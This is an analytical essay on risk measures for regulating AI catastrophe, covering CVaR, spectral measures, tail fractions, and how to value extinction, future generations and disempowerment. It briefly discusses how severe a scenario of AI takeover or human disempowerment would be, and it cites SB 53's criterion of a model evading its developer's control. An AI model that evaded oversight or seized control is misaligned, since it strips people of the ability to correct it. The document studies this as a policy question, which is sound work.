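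AI companies have not published value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their safety policies and found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI came fairly close on severity by quantifying severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody could work out an implied cap.

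### The argument for CVaR, premise by premise

The argument for moving from a probability cap to CVaR seems to need five premises:

1. A rule about AI catastrophe should depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.
2. A probability cap doesn't depend on severity beyond its threshold.
3. CVaR does depend on it, and so separates extinction from lesser catastrophes.
4. CVaR gives rare disasters weight that expected loss fails to give them.
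5. If one plan is more dangerous than another, its CVaR is higher.

No calculation can show that a risk limit should take severity into account, but the case for it depends partly on who bears the loss. Sarykalin and colleagues remark that a trader may prefer VaR, because he won't pay for an enormous loss himself and can move to another firm if he is fired. The company's owner has to cover the loss and will probably prefer CVaR. An AI developer resembles the trader in some ways. Extinction would kill the developer too, but that would be only a tiny part of the total loss. The public is in the owner's position and has good reason to want a limit that takes severity into account.

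The two 0.9% risks support the claim that a cap leaves severity out, because a 1% cap allows both even though one would kill 8,000 times as many people as the other.

CVaR includes severity, but it separates extinction from other disasters only as far as the loss numbers do. It is an average, and very different tails can have the same average. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) compares two normally distributed losses, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about 1.33 at a 1% tail fraction, although the second can produce much higher losses. *Viewing Risk Measures as Information* (2011) describes three loss distributions that all have an expected shortfall of 10 at a 5% tail fraction. Larger losses are more likely than smaller ones in the first, less likely in the second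 and equally likely in the third.

With deaths as the losses, a 0.9% chance of extinction has a CVaR of 7.2 billion. A plan certain to kill 7.2 billion people and leave 800 million alive has the same CVaR. If the second plan were certain to kill 7 billion instead, a regulator who minimised CVaR would have to choose it over the 0.9% chance of extinction. By expected loss, that choice makes sense only if extinction is more than 111 times as bad as 7 billion deaths. Some people think it is, because of the future generations who would never live, but that judgment has to go into S because CVaR doesn't supply it.

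The argument is weakest in its comparison with expected loss. When q + r is below α, CVaR is expected loss divided by α, so it gives extinction no more weight relative to a lesser catastrophe than expected loss does. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives a common version of the premise, that expected-value objectives "can overlook tail risks", which is false in this case.

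Extinction can make up a larger share of CVaR than of expected loss when smaller harms are common. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths. Extinction contributes 8,000 of the 13,000 expected deaths, or about 62%. With α at 1%, it contributes 800,000 of a CVaR of about 810,000, or almost 99%, because the tail leaves out nearly all of the 5,000 expected deaths from the smaller disaster. The plan would therefore meet a CVaR limit of a million deaths but not an expected-loss limit of 10,000. Extinction's contribution to CVaR is still no larger than its contribution to the expected loss divided by α.

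The last premise, that a more dangerous plan has a higher CVaR, is false when CVaR saturates. The axioms of coherence allow this, because monotonicity permits ties. A plan with a 5% chance of extinction and one with a 50% chance both fail any CVaR limit below 8 billion deaths. If one of them were going to happen anyway, CVaR would give a regulator no reason to prefer the safer one.

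## How bad extinction, disempowerment and recoverable catastrophe are

Calculating a VaR only requires ranking the possible outcomes from mildest to worst. Calculating a CVaR also requires deciding how much worse one outcome is than another, because a CVaR averages numbers, so their size matters. Death tolls have been the measure so far, but they don't capture how bad disempowerment is, and people who care about future generations think they badly understate the harm of extinction.

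### Why a ranking is enough for VaR but not for CVaR

Suppose someone replaces every loss L with f(L), where f is any increasing function, such as the square of the number of deaths. For a finite list of outcomes,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(f(L)) = f(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)).$$

If the numbers assigned to outcomes change but their order doesn't, the worst 1% of cases stay the same, and so does the mildest of them. VaR is then the same outcome with a different number, so a plan with a lower VaR than another has a lower VaR on every scale that ranks the outcomes in the same order. Comparing plans by VaR therefore requires only an ordinal scale, which is one where only the order of the numbers has meaning.

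Changing the scale used to measure losses can reverse a CVaR comparison, unless the change affects only the unit or zero point (f(L) = aL + b, with a > 0). CVaR comparisons therefore need a cardinal scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful.

In an example with a tail fraction of 1%, Plan A has a 0.2% chance of causing extinction, and Plan B has a 2% chance of killing 2 billion people.

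| Loss assigned to extinction | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0 | 2 billion | 1.6 billion | 2 billion |
| 16 billion | 0 | 2 billion | 3.2 billion | 2 billion |

Both rows rank the outcomes identically: no harm, then 2 billion deaths, then extinction. Plan A has the lower VaR in both rows, but it has the lower CVaR only in the first, while plan B has the lower CVaR in the second. The CVaR order flips when the loss from extinction passes 10 billion, only a quarter more than the number of people alive. Someone who gave even modest weight to future generations would set the loss higher than that.

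With three outcomes, the regulator has to supply only one number, the ratio of the loss from extinction to the loss from the lesser catastrophe. The regulator can find it by asking what chance of extinction would be as bad as the lesser catastrophe happening for certain. If the answer is one in ten, then extinction is ten times as bad for someone who weighs losses by their probabilities.

### Deaths and money

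The simplest scale counts the deaths of people now alive, which puts extinction at 8 billion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that this is enough. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so extinction could cut off nearly all of human history.

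Everyone in this dispute ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but they disagree about how much worse each is than the next. Those differences affect CVaR but not a probability cap. In a world of 8 billion people, going from peace to 99% killed means 7.92 billion deaths, and going from 99% to 100% adds 80 million. By deaths alone, the first step is 99 times as large. The two steps are equal if extinction counts as 15.84 billion deaths, and Parfit's view that the second step is very much greater requires a far higher figure.

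Losses can also be measured in money, and economists often convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US government agencies use roughly this figure or a somewhat higher one.

If each death is valued at $10 million, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, about 700 times the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that sum, and it isn't clear that it means much. The $10 million figure is based on how people trade small risks to themselves against ordinary spending, and we can learn little from those choices about what value to put on everyone dying at once.

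Multiplying every death toll by $10 million doesn't change any CVaR comparison. This is mainly useful for adding property damage to deaths, since $1 billion of damage then counts as 100 deaths. The conversion doesn't count people who have not been born.

### Future generations

A welfare scale can count them, but the loss from extinction then depends on how long and how well humanity would otherwise have lived. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán values the year 2023 at roughly 8 billion people times 0.85 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as 1). In the simplest version of the model, every year is worth the same and the risk of extinction is a constant r per year, so the expected future is worth about 1/r years. That is about 450 years at an annual risk of 0.2229% (a 20% chance of extinction per century) and 10,000 years at an annual risk of 0.01%.

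Oddly, this means that the more dangerous someone expects the future to be, the less there is to lose from extinction now. Muñoz Morán credits this point to earlier work by Toby Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski. A regulator who was pessimistic about every coming century would assign a smaller loss to extinction and so allow an AI developer a higher chance of causing it. Pessimism about the present century alone has much less effect. An annual extinction risk of 0.2229% for a hundred years, and 0.01% after that, still gives an expected future of about 8,100 years.

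Growth in value can matter even more than extinction risk. With a 1% chance of extinction per century and constant value, the future is worth about 100 times as much as the first century. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the multiple rises to about 10,000. Muñoz Morán also models value growing with the square and the cube of time. The cube is a common choice for modelling expansion to other planets.

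Estimates of how many people could live in future vary enormously. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports a low estimate from Matheney of 10¹⁶ lives if humanity stays on Earth, and another estimate of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated minds if it spreads widely through space. The next table shows how such estimates affect the highest chance of extinction permitted by a CVaR limit of 1 million lives with a tail fraction of 1%. That chance is αC/S, as before, and αC is 10,000 lives. The second and third rows assume today's population and lives of 75 years.

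| Lives that extinction would cost | Loss S | Highest permitted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 800,000 |
| 450 years of human life | 48 billion | 1 in 4.8 million |
| 10,000 years of human life | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 110 million |
| A long future on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in a trillion |
| Simulated minds across space | 10⁵⁸ | 1 in 10⁵⁴ |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 0 |

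So the same limit could permit a chance of extinction of about one in a million, one in a trillion or zero. The last row is a real possibility in this kind of model. Muñoz Morán points out that if time has no end, the value of reducing extinction risk could in principle be infinite. Every plan with any chance of extinction would then have an infinite CVaR. The regulator would have to refuse all of them, and couldn't use CVaR to distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction from a 50% chance.

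A regulator who adopted 10¹⁶ could try to restore the looser cap by raising the limit C in proportion, from 1 million lives to 1.25 trillion. But a plan certain to kill 7 billion people would then pass easily, provided humanity could recover. With a single CVaR limit, it seems hard to value the far future this highly and still restrain lesser disasters.

If future lives count, a small chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe can also matter more than the immediate deaths. Suppose a pandemic kills a million people and has a one-in-a-billion chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. If the future would otherwise hold 10¹⁶ lives, that chance adds an expected loss of 10 million lives, ten times the death toll. If only people alive now count, it adds almost nothing. How bad Parfit's war that kills 99% of people would be likewise depends on whether civilisation recovers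 and whether future lives count. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) counts a war or pandemic as similarly bad to extinction if advanced civilisation never returns and the survivors stay at subsistence level.

People disagree about how bad extinction would be, and risk modelling can't settle these disagreements. Not everyone thinks that the future lives extinction would prevent should count. Greaves, who reviews the disagreements, notes that it isn't clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for someone. On some of these views, S would stay near 8 billion. People who give very strong priority to reducing suffering, or who think humans do more harm than good to other species, may not regard extinction as bad at all.

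### Lost potential

Writers on existential risk often define the worst catastrophes by the loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom (2013) includes premature extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Toby Ord (2020) uses a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions cover disasters that kill no one, so they are useful here. But they only classify outcomes, and calculating CVaR requires a number for each outcome.

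Potential is hard to quantify. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects with the case of a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future has barely changed, so almost no potential is lost by this measure, although the prospects are terrible. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available policy. This measure also fails to capture what is bad about permanent dictatorships, because a good policy may still be available even though humanity can't be expected to follow it. Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value, which makes this scale the same as the welfare scale.

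She also proposes a definition that comes close to what CVaR requires. An event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by a large fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would take away. She suggests that 90% or 50% would be a reasonable fraction. Someone could use the fraction itself as the severity:

$$\text{severity of an event} = \frac{\text{expected value lost through the event}}{\text{expected value lost through extinction}}.$$

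Extinction has a severity of 1. Severity depends only on differences in value, so nobody has to decide which future is worth zero. But it still depends on the disputed question of how much future generations count. A million deaths has a severity of about 1/8,000 if only people now alive count, and about one in ten billion if 10¹⁶ future lives count too.

Cremer and Kemp think the approach depends on an unusual set of values. In Bostrom's scheme, a technological plateau is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress falls into the same class as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this implausible. They recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of how good or bad extinction would be, and want more democratic deliberation about the values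 involved. A regulator with a CVaR limit couldn't keep the two separate, because the limit has no meaning until somebody chooses S.

### Disempowerment

If severity is measured in deaths, a lasting AI takeover of the world that kills no one has a severity of zero. Hardly anyone who worries about disempowerment would accept that number, but it's difficult to choose the right one.

The case for placing disempowerment near extinction rests mostly on its permanence. Greaves puts extinction in the same class as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and under which most future people live in very bad conditions. In both cases, most of the loss falls on later generations. Permanent loss of control also means people can't correct whatever goes wrong afterwards. Survivors of a terrible war may rebuild, but disempowered humans would have to rely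 on the goodwill of whoever or whatever is in charge, perhaps for millions of years. One might also value self-government apart from its effect on welfare, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of this sort of value could count.

The main argument for placing disempowerment far below extinction is that people would still be alive, and might live well. Greaves observes that even replacing humans with another species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the newcomers are intelligent and sentient. Takeover by AI that isn't sentient need not be one either, if the AI later creates many beings with good lives. If replacement need not be a catastrophe, the case should be stronger still for a takeover that leaves humans alive and comfortable. One could add that most people already have almost no say in where the world is heading, so losing humanity's collective control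 might change their lives less than the word "disempowerment" suggests.

These arguments are partly about different futures. A benevolent AI government and a brutal one are both disempowerment, but their losses needn't be similar, so a list of scenarios should probably give them separate rows. Even then, people who agreed on every fact about the benevolent government could disagree about whether losing control is a serious loss in itself.

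The limit permits much more or less risk of disempowerment depending on how bad the regulator rates it. Suppose extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, the tail fraction is 1%, the CVaR limit is a million deaths, and disempowerment is the only possible catastrophe. If disempowerment is rated 90% as bad as extinction, the limit permits a 1.4 in a million chance of it. If it is rated 1% as bad, the limit permits a 125 in a million chance. If it is rated no worse than a million deaths, the limit permits a plan that is certain to cause it.

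People may not know whether a takeover is permanent. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still has hope. She distinguishes definitions of catastrophe based on how things turn out from those based on expected value at the time, and the distinction affects CVaR. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a takeover. Half of all takeovers are permanent and cause a loss of S, the same as extinction, while the rest end quickly and do negligible harm. If the regulator enters takeover as one scenario with an average loss of S/2, CVaR at a 1% tail fraction is S/2. If the regulator enters permanent and temporary takeovers separately, the permanent ones fill the tail and CVaR is S. The expected loss is 1% of S either way. Entering them separately seems better, since averaging within a scenario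 removes the bad cases that CVaR is supposed to capture.

### A scale between baseline and orthogonal value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures catastrophe by a designer's preferences rather than by the number of deaths. These preferences give each state of the world a reward. The value of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted, and an AI agent's performance is the expected value if the designer deploys it. The paper compares this performance with two reference points.

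- Baseline value, V^∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below it is harmful.
- Orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it is a random sequence of states, independent of the reward function, with the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

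For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the baseline better than an arbitrary world. Marklund and colleagues do not use the best possible outcome as a reference point because falling short of it can still leave people better off. They do not use the worst possible outcome either, because a malicious agent would aim for that, and they are concerned with AI that causes disaster while pursuing something else, as people harm animals by clearing a rainforest.

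The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid in which the designer wants to be near one square and far from another. Human activity has already brought the world close to the good square and keeps moving it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. Orthogonal value is zero, because a path chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to approach one as the other. An agent with a performance of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

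They use the computer game Minecraft to argue that a fall to orthogonal value would be a catastrophe. Players build cities out of blocks, and a random arrangement of a billion blocks almost certainly contains no city. It almost certainly contains nothing the designer would find hideous either, so orthogonal value is far above the worst case.

On this scale, the severity of disempowerment depends on how much of what people value survives it. The definition can't be used with CVaR as it stands, because performance is already an expectation. An agent with a 10% chance of reducing the world to orthogonal value, and otherwise no effect, is only 0.1-catastrophic. A regulator would have to calculate the fraction (V^∅ − V)/(V^∅ − V^⊥) for each outcome and then take the tail average.

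The discount also fixes in advance how much future generations count. At 1% a year, an endless future of equally good years is worth about 100 such years. Extinction therefore can't be an infinite loss, but people a thousand years from now count for almost nothing. Since all the values are the designer's, a designer who didn't mind human disempowerment would record no loss from it.

### What laws and surveys count as catastrophic

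Lawmakers and survey designers have mostly avoided these problems by setting a floor and calling every harm above it "catastrophic". California's SB 53 has two floors, 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to either counts as catastrophic, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. The harm must come from a single incident in which an AI model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

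The floor of 50 people is somewhat arbitrary. It was 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Researchers have since adopted the lower number. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that he and his co-authors based their definition of a major AI-enabled terror event on certain frontier AI laws, with the same floors of 50 people and $1 billion.

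Surveys can set the floor for catastrophe much higher. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to divide their probability for each of 24 AI risks among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophic, began at 1 million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Fifty deaths counted only as "substantial", two levels lower. They first set the financial floor at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing suggested that AI already causes more damage than that.

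| Source of the floor | People | Money | Floor as a share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | 1 in 160 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | 1 in 8,000 |

The floors for people and money don't match well either. The Californian floors work out to $20 million per person, fairly close to the usual value of a statistical life, but the survey's floors work out to $100,000 per death. At $10 million per life, a loss of $100 billion would count as 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the survey's floor for deaths.

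Disempowerment fits awkwardly under both the Californian definition and that of Saeri and colleagues. A loss of control that injured nobody would meet the Californian definition only if it damaged property or caused its loss. Saeri and colleagues count "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, but acknowledge that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million. Even 100 million deaths is only 1/80 of the toll of extinction, while Greaves would place a sufficiently grim and permanent dictatorship close to extinction in severity.

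The survey also shows how easily a ranking can become a cardinal scale without anyone defending the numbers. Its average severity scores are based on numbering the five levels from 1 to 5, which treats each step as equally large. AI with dangerous capabilities and competitive races between developers both score 3.49, although the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and the second 16.6% (the confidence intervals overlap). If the catastrophic level counted as 100 instead of 5 and the other levels stayed the same, the scores would be about 24 and 19.

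A regulator also can't calculate CVaR from the chance of passing a floor. Suppose the 21.5% referred to deaths alone. The worst 1% of cases would then all be catastrophic, and CVaR at that tail fraction could be anywhere from 1 million to 8 billion deaths, depending on how much of the 21.5% was a chance of extinction.

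## Choosing the tail fraction and the weights within the tail

To calculate CVaR, a regulator must choose a tail fraction, even after settling how bad each kind of catastrophe is. The tail fraction determines which disasters count, because CVaR gives no weight to cases outside the tail. Other risk measures reduce the weight gradually, so the regulator has to choose a whole curve of weights.

### What the tail fraction changes

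Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of killing a million people, and at most one of these happens.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR | CVaR if the chance of extinction were 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 1% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 5% | 3.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 20% | 800.5 million | 400.5 million |
| 100% | 160.1 million | 80.1 million |

The last row is the expected loss. Once α falls to 2%, CVaR equals the worst possible loss. Halving the chance of extinction roughly halves CVaR in the last three rows, but in the first two CVaR stays at that maximum.

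A larger tail fraction covers more cases, but it also makes the rule more lenient unless the limit C is lowered too. If extinction is the only possible catastrophe and C stays at a million deaths, increasing the tail fraction from 1% to 20% raises the permitted chance of extinction from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 40,000.

If the regulator raises α and lowers C to keep αC at 10,000 deaths, the permitted chance of extinction doesn't change, but the rule becomes stricter about everything else. A plan certain to kill 900,000 people passes with α at 1% and C at a million, but fails with α at 20% and C at 50,000. If no outcome counts as a gain, raising α while holding αC fixed never allows a plan that failed before. The strictest such rule has α at 100%, which makes it a limit on expected deaths.

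### Possible grounds for a tail fraction

The tail fraction α determines how many cases to average, so it need not match a regulator's cap on the probability of catastrophe. A regulator with a 1% cap might still set α at 1%, since a CVaR limit at the same threshold then guarantees the cap. But if a very cautious regulator matched α to a cap of one in a million, CVaR would saturate almost immediately.

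The regulator could instead choose the α that makes CVaR about as large as the old VaR. Banking supervisors' choice of 2.5% fits this approach, because for normally distributed losses the average over the worst 2.5% nearly equals VaR at 1%. No α achieves this for a plan with a 0.9% chance of extinction and no other harm, because its VaR at 1% is zero and its CVaR is at least 72 million deaths whatever the tail fraction.

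One way to avoid saturation is to keep α above the highest credible probability of extinction, but it's hard to say which estimates are credible. The 21.5% figure from Saeri and colleagues' survey, for example, also covers disasters far smaller than extinction. To be safe, a regulator might choose 50%. But when no outcome counts as a gain, CVaR is at most the expected loss divided by α, so at 50% it can't be more than twice the expected loss. That gives up most of the extra emphasis on bad cases. Also, as experts become more worried, α goes up, and if C stays fixed, the permitted chance of extinction perversely goes up too.

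The regulator could also try to infer α from how people treat other risks. Suppose a household faces a 0.1% chance of losing a $400,000 house, an expected loss of $400, and would pay at most $800 for full insurance. If the household judges risks by CVaR, the CVaR of going uninsured is $400/α, so a limit of $800 implies that α is 50%. If α were 1%, the household would pay up to $40,000 for the same policy, which hardly anyone would do.

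This inference assumes that losing the whole house is exactly 100 times as bad as losing $4,000. If it is more than 100 times as bad, the household might pay $800 without giving bad cases any extra weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, distinguishes these two reasons for avoiding a gamble and notes that a person may have either or both. Many people also buy lottery tickets, which a CVaR minimiser would never do at the usual prices. Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, mention one possible explanation, that people give extra weight to both the worst and the best outcomes, but such weights conflict with coherence. Even if a household's attitude were clear, it's doubtful that a choice about one house should settle how a government treats a risk to everyone.

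### Spectral risk measures

CVaR treats a case just inside the tail as fully relevant and a case just outside it as irrelevant. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced a wider class of measures that needn't have this sharp edge. A spectral risk measure ranks the cases from worst (u = 0) to best (u = 1) and takes a weighted average of the losses:

$$\rho_\varphi(L) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

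The weighting function φ, called the risk spectrum, has to meet three conditions.

- φ is never negative. With a negative weight somewhere, making those cases worse could lower the measured risk.
- φ never decreases as cases get worse, so φ(u) is at least φ(v) whenever u is below v. Subadditivity depends on this.
- φ integrates to one. Translation invariance depends on this.

Acerbi proves that a weighted average of this form is coherent if and only if φ meets all three conditions. For CVaR, φ is a step function that equals 1/α for the worst α share of cases and zero for the rest. VaR breaks the second condition because it puts all its weight on a single rank and none on the cases worse than that.

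Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, study an exponential spectrum, which in the present notation is

$$\varphi(u) = \frac{a\,e^{-au}}{1-e^{-a}}, \quad a>0.$$

A larger a puts more of the weight on the worst cases. When a is 100, the very worst cases get a weight of 100, the same as under CVaR with a 1% tail fraction. The weight then falls to about 37 at the 1% mark and 14 at the 2% mark, and never reaches zero.

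If extinction has probability q, its total weight is the area under φ from zero to q, which is (1 − e^(−aq))/(1 − e^(−a)). At q = 2% and a = 100, this is 0.865. The million-death disaster gets almost all of the remaining 0.135, so the measure is 0.865 × 8 billion + 0.135 × 1 million, or about 6.92 billion. The next table varies the chance of extinction and keeps the chance of a million deaths at 10%.

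| Chance of extinction | CVaR, α = 1% | Exponential, a = 100 | Exponential, a = 5 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 billion | 5.06 billion | 393 million | 80.1 million |
| 2% | 8 billion | 6.92 billion | 767 million | 160.1 million |
| 4% | 8 billion | 7.85 billion | 1.46 billion | 320.1 million |
| 50% | 8 billion | 8.00 billion | 7.39 billion | 4 billion |

Both exponential measures rise with every increase in the chance of extinction, even where CVaR stays at 8 billion. With a at 100, though, the increases soon become tiny. Cutting the chance of extinction from 50% to 5% lowers the measure by only 54 million deaths, while cutting it from 1% to 0.9% lowers it by about 310 million, so a safety budget would still go to the wrong precaution, as it did under CVaR. With a at 5, the larger cut lowers the measure by 5.6 billion and the smaller one by 38 million, which seems much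 more sensible. But this measure weights a very unlikely extinction only about five times as heavily as the expected loss does.

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable because the weights must add up to one. When a is 100, the worst 1% of cases get 63% of the weight, which leaves 37% for the other 99% of cases.

### Mixtures of tail averages

Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs with different tail fractions. Shigeo Kusuoka proved a more general result in 2001, which *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) states in full. Under mild technical conditions, any coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution equals the highest value given by some set of such mixtures. Van Beesten explains in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) that spectral measures need only one mixture. They differ from the other measures in that the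 risks of two losses add up when the losses always rise and fall together, so that neither offsets the other.

This explains why the exponential measure keeps rising with the chance of extinction. With a = 100, it is a mixture of CVaRs whose tail fractions average about 2%. Once the chance of extinction reaches 2%, every CVaR with a tail fraction of 2% or less has saturated, but the others, about 41% of the mixture, still rise.

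A regulator could also choose a much simpler mixture that people could understand without knowing what an exponential is, such as half CVaR at a 1% tail fraction and half expected loss. For the plan with a 2% chance of extinction, this gives about 4.08 billion deaths, and for a 50% chance it gives 6 billion. Cutting the chance from 50% to 5% lowers the mixture by 1.8 billion, and cutting it from 1% to 0.9% lowers it by about 404 million. The mixture therefore ranks the two precautions sensibly, and it still gives a rare extinction about 50 times its weight in the expected loss.

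### Weighting probabilities by rank

Spectral measures change how much each probability counts, and the change depends on how bad the outcome is compared with the alternatives. Write W(p) for the total weight on the worst p share of cases, which is the area under φ from zero to p. The weight on an outcome with loss x is then

$$W\big(P(L \ge x)\big) - W\big(P(L > x)\big).$$

The expected loss has W(p) = p, and CVaR has W(p) = min(p/α, 1). Writers on insurance and finance call W a distortion function and the result a distortion risk measure, while decision theorists call such rules rank-dependent. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) describes CVaR as a rank-dependent evaluation with a linear utility function, meaning that it uses the losses without transforming them.

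Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility is also rank-dependent, but it starts from the good outcomes. It orders the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and begins with the utility of the worst. It then adds each improvement on the previous outcome, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$\mathrm{REU} = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least as good as } x_i)\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

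The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is a day at the beach, worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected utility is 4. Someone with r(p) = p² values it at 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12, because they weight each possible improvement by less than its probability.

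CVaR is the special case where utility is minus the loss and

$$r(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

In the earlier plan with a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of doing better than extinction is 98%. With α at 5%, r(0.98) is 0.6. The chance of no deaths is 88%, and r(0.88) is zero. The risk-weighted utility is therefore −8 billion + 0.6 × (8 billion − 1 million) = −3,200,600,000, which is the negative of the CVaR.

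With α at 1%, saturation keeps r at zero until the chance of survival, p, passes 99%. A precaution that cuts the chance of extinction from 50% to 5% therefore leaves r at zero, because it raises p only to 95%.

Buchak's 2023 article allows flat stretches in r, though it mentions that one might rule them out. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) says that Buchak's earlier book does rule them out, because improving any possible outcome should count for something. By that standard, CVaR is only a limiting case of the theory. Easwaran also shows that a rule can give the worst outcome infinite weight, and so priority over everything else, without being indifferent to some improvements. Such a rule still ranks a 5% chance of extinction above a 50% chance.

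The theory keeps the severity of outcomes, in u, apart from the attitude to risk, in r, but the two are harder to separate when a regulator tries to measure them. Suppose the regulator asks people what chance of extinction would be as bad as a lesser catastrophe that is sure to happen, and they answer one in ten. If they go by expected loss, extinction is ten times as bad for them, and the answer gives the right ratio of severities. If they go by CVaR with a 20% tail fraction, a 10% chance of extinction gets half the weight, so the same answer means that extinction is only twice as bad. With a tail fraction of 10% or less, it would mean that extinction is no worse than the lesser catastrophe. The regulator therefore needs to know which rule people are using before turning their answers into severities.

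### Grounds for one shape over another

Coherence allows any φ that meets the three conditions, and Acerbi says that financial arguments alone give no natural choice among them. He regards φ as a way for investors to express their own attitude to risk. Buchak likewise denies that only one r is rational. This freedom is more of a problem for a regulator, who chooses on behalf of people with different attitudes.

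Still, some weight functions are easier to defend than others. Dowd and Cotter object that CVaR is neutral between better and worse outcomes within the tail, and think someone averse to risk might want the weights to keep rising as outcomes get worse. For extinction, a stronger objection is that CVaR gives zero weight to outcomes outside the tail, which makes it saturate. Any φ that stays above zero at every rank avoids saturation, at least formally.

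At the other end, it matters whether φ stays finite as cases get worse. Dowd and Cotter also study a power spectrum, for which W(p) = p^c with c between 0 and 1. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* lists the same curve as "proportional hazards". With c at 0.5, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gets 1,000 times its weight in the expected loss, and a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a million times its weight. A regulator using this curve could spend most of its effort on scenarios whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

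Dowd and Cotter reject the power spectrum for a different reason. They take c from a standard utility function, where a higher c means more aversion to risk, but for normally distributed losses the measure falls from 0.70 at c = 0.5 to 0.10 at c = 0.9. The problem comes from using a utility function to set the weights. The curve itself is coherent, and it behaves sensibly if one treats a lower c as more cautious.

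Bassett and colleagues describe a family of curves with a more intuitive meaning. If W(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^m, where m is a whole number, the measure is the expected worst loss in m independent runs of the gamble. With m at 100, the plan with a 2% chance of extinction scores 6.94 billion, almost the same as under the exponential with a at 100. Choosing m is as arbitrary as choosing a, but people can at least discuss whether to judge a plan by the worst of 10 imagined runs or the worst of 100.

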